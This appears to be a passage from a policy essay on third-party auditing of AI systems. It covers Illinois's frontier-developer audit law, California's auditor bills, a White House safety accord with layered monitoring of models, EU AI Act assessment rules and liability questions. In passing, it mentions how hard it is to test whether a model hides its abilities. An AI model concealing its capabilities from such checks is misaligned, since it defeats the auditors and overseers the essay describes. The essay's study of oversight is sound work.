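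The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the same redacted version, so they may find it hard to tell whether a redaction was justified.

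A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and an honest audit report could provide most of the evidence, so a developer has some reason to prefer a lenient auditor. The Act's penalties do not apply to auditors. The lead auditor has to sign the report, though, and a dishonest auditor might still face a claim under other laws, such as fraud laws.

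The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework under the Act starts on the same day, so an auditor hired that January would have little record of compliance to examine. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first public report could easily come out in 2029.

Illinois avoids one of the main problems with New York City's hiring law, which is that nobody knows which employers it covers. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that do. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. The list can't include companies that ignore the law, but there are so few frontier developers that people would notice a missing name.

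### California and Virginia

California began with the auditors. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that both bills became law on 9 September.

Under SB 813, "independent verification organisations" would assess AI models and systems. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the state's Government Operations Agency will convene working groups to set standards and procedures for these organisations. CIO Dive says the assessments would check whether AI systems comply with state law. A late version of the bill in GovBuddy's *SB 813* required each designated organisation to report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting at least 12 months after its designation.

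An earlier, more ambitious draft would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The minimum standards would have covered whether a system complied with the law, and the advanced standards whether it substantially exceeded the law's requirements. The commission would also have written procedures for suspending or removing auditors. Buyers would learn more from two levels of standards than from one, and the working groups could still recommend having two.

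AB 1405 creates the register and, according to the Transparency Coalition, bans anyone who has not registered from offering or carrying out an AI audit. CIO Dive says the bill includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarised a draft in March that prohibited conflicts of interest and the unauthorised disclosure of information. Another California Assembly analysis describes an early version that would have let the public report an auditor's misconduct through a state website.

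Complaints of this kind would probably catch only the most obvious misconduct. A customer who reads a certificate can't tell whether the auditor ran the tests, and a company that gets a lenient audit has no reason to complain. Random repeat checks like those in Gujarat would catch more.

Registration also identifies auditors but does not show that they are competent, unless the state tests their competence first. Virginia may go further by licensing AI auditors. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study how a state agency could do this and to recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition, which supports such laws, expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. It advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the Californian ones.

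### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

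The accord is voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but did not say who might sit on it.

In December the companies agreed that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditor may therefore start work a month before the company has settled what its controls should achieve. This could be useful if the auditor criticises the draft standards without helping to write them. The companies have not agreed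 on a date for finishing the audits.

The best-known criticism of the accord comes from Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, the audit firm that certified Workday and IBM. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties and independent reviews of their work. These rules would suit an established, accredited firm and might make it harder for a small research group to compete.

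The criticism is still correct. Anthropic could probably meet the commitment with METR, which takes no payment from developers, or with Accenture, which Anthropic pays. Another company could hire the consultancy that designed its controls and give it three weeks and a narrow contract. In each case, the company could truthfully say that it had used an outside assessor, but the amount of scrutiny would differ greatly.

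The board committee could help with this if it could hire and dismiss the auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives that power to the audit committees of listed companies, so that managers don't choose who checks their accounts. Under the accord, the committee oversees the auditor's work and receives the reports. Its members owe their duties to the company, so they would guard better against managers who hide problems from the board than against a whole company that would rather not know.

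### Which systems need an outside body in Europe

The EU AI Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. One is AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The other is AI for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control.

A product in the first group goes through the approval process that its own safety law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added. If the product already needs an outside assessment, that assessment also covers the AI. A program like Epic's sepsis alarm would probably count as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

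In Europe, most of the listed uses do not need an outside assessor. A company that sells hiring software, for example, checks its own quality management system and technical documents, signs a declaration of compliance and puts the CE mark on the software. It registers the system in an EU database and keeps its documents for ten years in case a regulator asks for them. The regulator can inspect the company later, but no outsider has to examine the software before employers use it. Software that warns a nurse about a patient, by contrast, will often need an outside assessor.

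Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the exception among the listed uses. Their makers can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official European standards or specifications that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an assessor that a national authority has approved and reported to the European Commission. If the police or immigration authorities are going to use the system, a public regulator does the assessment instead.

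The company chooses and pays the notified body. The body must not have helped design the system, must not do consultancy that could compromise its independence, and normally has to carry liability insurance. It examines the company's quality system and documents and can get full access to the training and testing data. It can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters if nothing else is enough to determine whether the system complies. Neither the Illinois law nor the White House accord clearly provides this legal right to white-box access. Certificates for biometric systems last up to four years, compared with 12 months for ForHumanity's, although a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

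A notified body that breaks its duties can lose its approval and faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These are the only serious penalties for bad auditors in any of the rules described here, and they may not be enforced. PIP, a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect the implants or make surprise visits, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, about 11 years after the fraud came to light.

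The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A seller of hiring software, which is a listed use, therefore does not have to assess itself until December 2027.

### Evaluators under the EU's code of practice

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine companies under it since August 2026. The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers can show that they comply through a voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign.

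The code requires developers to evaluate these models themselves and also to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early enough for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 working days as one way to search. A developer that skips the outside evaluation because it found no evaluator has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risk.

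After release, the developer also has to give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, along with its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as they behave responsibly. This is close to the safe harbours that Klyman and colleagues proposed.

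These are evaluations rather than audits, because the evaluator does not have to decide whether the developer complied with the code. The developer includes any available reports in a document for the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The code has no penalty for a careless evaluator, though the developer must explain to the AI Office why it considered the evaluator qualified.

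### Who checks the certifiers

Bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifying management systems of any kind. It bans them from offering consultancy on management systems and requires them to wait at least two years before certifying a system on which a related organisation has advised. The two-year wait is stricter than ForHumanity's 12-month bar. Certificates last three years, with a smaller check every year.

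ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, covering what the audit team needs to know about AI and how the certification body should work out the length of an audit. The rule on length partly addresses the problem in Gujarat, where auditors charged too little to do the work. A body that quotes for two days when the standard requires ten would have to explain the difference to its accreditor.

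An accreditor checks a certification body by reading files from past audits, interviewing staff and watching some audits. It can suspend or withdraw accreditation if the work is poor. Each EU country has a single national accreditor, and these accreditors are not allowed to compete with one another, so a certification body can't easily look for a lenient one. The United States has several accreditors, and certification bodies can choose among them.

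Accreditation is usually optional. Unless a law or a customer requires it, a firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without any accreditor having reviewed its work, and those certificates may look much like accredited ones. Buyers should check that the certificate carries an accreditor's mark and that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, because a certification body may be accredited for environmental management but not for AI.

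An accreditor does not measure the AI system either. It could approve an audit that confirmed only that the hiring company's committee had followed its procedure, so it could also miss the committee's mistake about employment gaps.

### Do enough auditors exist?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on the bill, the Chamber's representative argued that AI auditing has no objective standards and no professional framework for judging auditors. A state register would therefore list people whose competence nobody had tested, and would "breed distrust". New York City's experience supports this argument, since some of its bias audits used random numbers in place of applicants' scores.

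The science of AI evaluation is also immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. More auditors would not solve this, because they would still need reliable tests, for example of whether a model is hiding its abilities.

The EU took the shortage into account. According to the AI Act's preamble, the law limits outside assessment at first partly because existing certifiers are experienced in product safety, and other AI systems pose different risks. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to uses such as hiring, but must consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

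A shortage of auditors is probably a smaller problem in Illinois, because the law covers so few companies. If it applies to six developers and each audit takes ten specialists half a year, the audits would need 30 person-years of work annually. If the field has 300 full-time evaluators, in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimate, and half work for developers or have other disqualifying ties, the audits would occupy a fifth of the remaining 150. That would be difficult but possible, and the developers have until 2028 to find auditors. A law that covered every seller of hiring software would need far more auditors, though the skills required could be more common.

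Ties to developers are harder to avoid. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement California's frontier AI law, illustrates how small the field is. By the time it came out in November, one of its 13 writers had moved to Anthropic and another to the California Office of Emergency Services, and one of its five advisers had gone to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but a state that wants auditors who understand frontier policy and have no recent connection with a developer will have few candidates.

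Supporters reply that a profession won't develop until the law requires audits, since few people train for work that nobody has to buy. At the hearing, the Transparency Coalition's chief executive called AB 1405 "a good first step" and compared registered AI auditors with the accountants investors rely on. The history of accountancy gives this argument some support. In the 1930s, American law began to require audits of companies that sold shares to the public, before accountants had agreed on some basic procedures. In 1938 investigators found that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had reported about $19 million of assets that did not exist, much of it inventory that the auditors had never physically checked. The profession made such checks standard the following year.

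The case also shows that requiring audits early can do harm, even though accountants in 1938 had advantages that AI auditors lack. They were already an organised profession, and anyone could see how to check a warehouse once the need was obvious. Laws would avoid some of this danger by starting with duties that auditors can already check, such as a developer's duty to run the tests it promised. They could wait to require a verdict on whether a developer's catastrophic risk is acceptably low until two competent teams tend to reach the same verdict.

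Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if a company cannot find an auditor. Under the EU code, a developer that has searched properly can go ahead without one. This is practical, but it gives developers a reason not to search very hard. Illinois has no such exception, so a developer might have to choose between hiring an auditor it knows is weak and paying a fine of up to $1 million. A better rule would let the state grant a short extension and publish the reason.

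### Can a certificate protect a company in court?

Frontier developers have reason to worry about lawsuits. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company at risk of such claims would like to show a court a clean audit. Critics fear this would make it harder for people the company has harmed to get compensation, even if the auditor never examined what harmed them.

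A law can create this protection directly. The version of SB 813 introduced in 2025 would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits for personal injury and property damage. CIO Dive and the Transparency Coalition mention no such defence in their accounts of the version that Newsom signed. Fathom, the bill's sponsor according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, continued to support it.

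The Illinois law gives no protection of this kind. It states that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. Only the attorney general can sue under it, but an injured person can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

Even without a special defence, a certificate may help in a negligence case, where the court must decide whether the company took reasonable care. American courts generally treat compliance with a recognised standard as evidence of care, not proof. The certificate should carry less weight if the audit did not cover the cause of the harm, but the injured person might need an expensive expert to explain this to a jury. Care matters much less in some other cases. For example, an employer can break American discrimination law by using a test that unjustifiably screens out a protected group, even unintentionally. Workday's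 certificates would therefore probably be of little use against a claim like Derek Mobley's if the software was shown to have that effect.

From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on product liability will treat software as a product. If an injured person shows that a product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that it was defective. If a company did meet the requirements, the court does not presume that the product was free of defects. Failing an assessment can hurt a company in court more than passing one helps it. The rules cover injury and damage to property or data, so they do not help rejected job applicants.

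Supporters of legal protection argue that companies need a reward for volunteering for audits, because an audit can find embarrassing faults and a plaintiff's lawyer could use the report against the company that paid for it. They expect that more companies would agree to strict standards if a certificate brought legal protection, and that the public might be safer overall even if some injured people recovered less in damages.

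The value of legal protection is also a problem. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $2 billion. Its expected loss is $40 million a year, so a certificate that halved the chance of losing would be worth $20 million a year, many times the cost of most audits. Many developers would volunteer for an audit, but they would also have far more to gain from a lenient auditor, and the auditor would know it. Legal protection therefore makes the auditor's independence more important. Neither California's register nor the Illinois ban on financial interests has yet been tested.

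If a state does protect audited developers from liability, it could reduce the harm by limiting that protection to what the auditor examined. A developer whose auditor had checked the security of its model weights could cite the report in a case about stolen weights, but not in one about a chatbot that encouraged self-harm. The developer would lose the protection if it had withheld evidence or materially changed the model since the audit. Injured people should also be able to sue a careless auditor, who would need enough insurance to pay them. Otherwise, a lenient audit could leave them with nobody to claim from.
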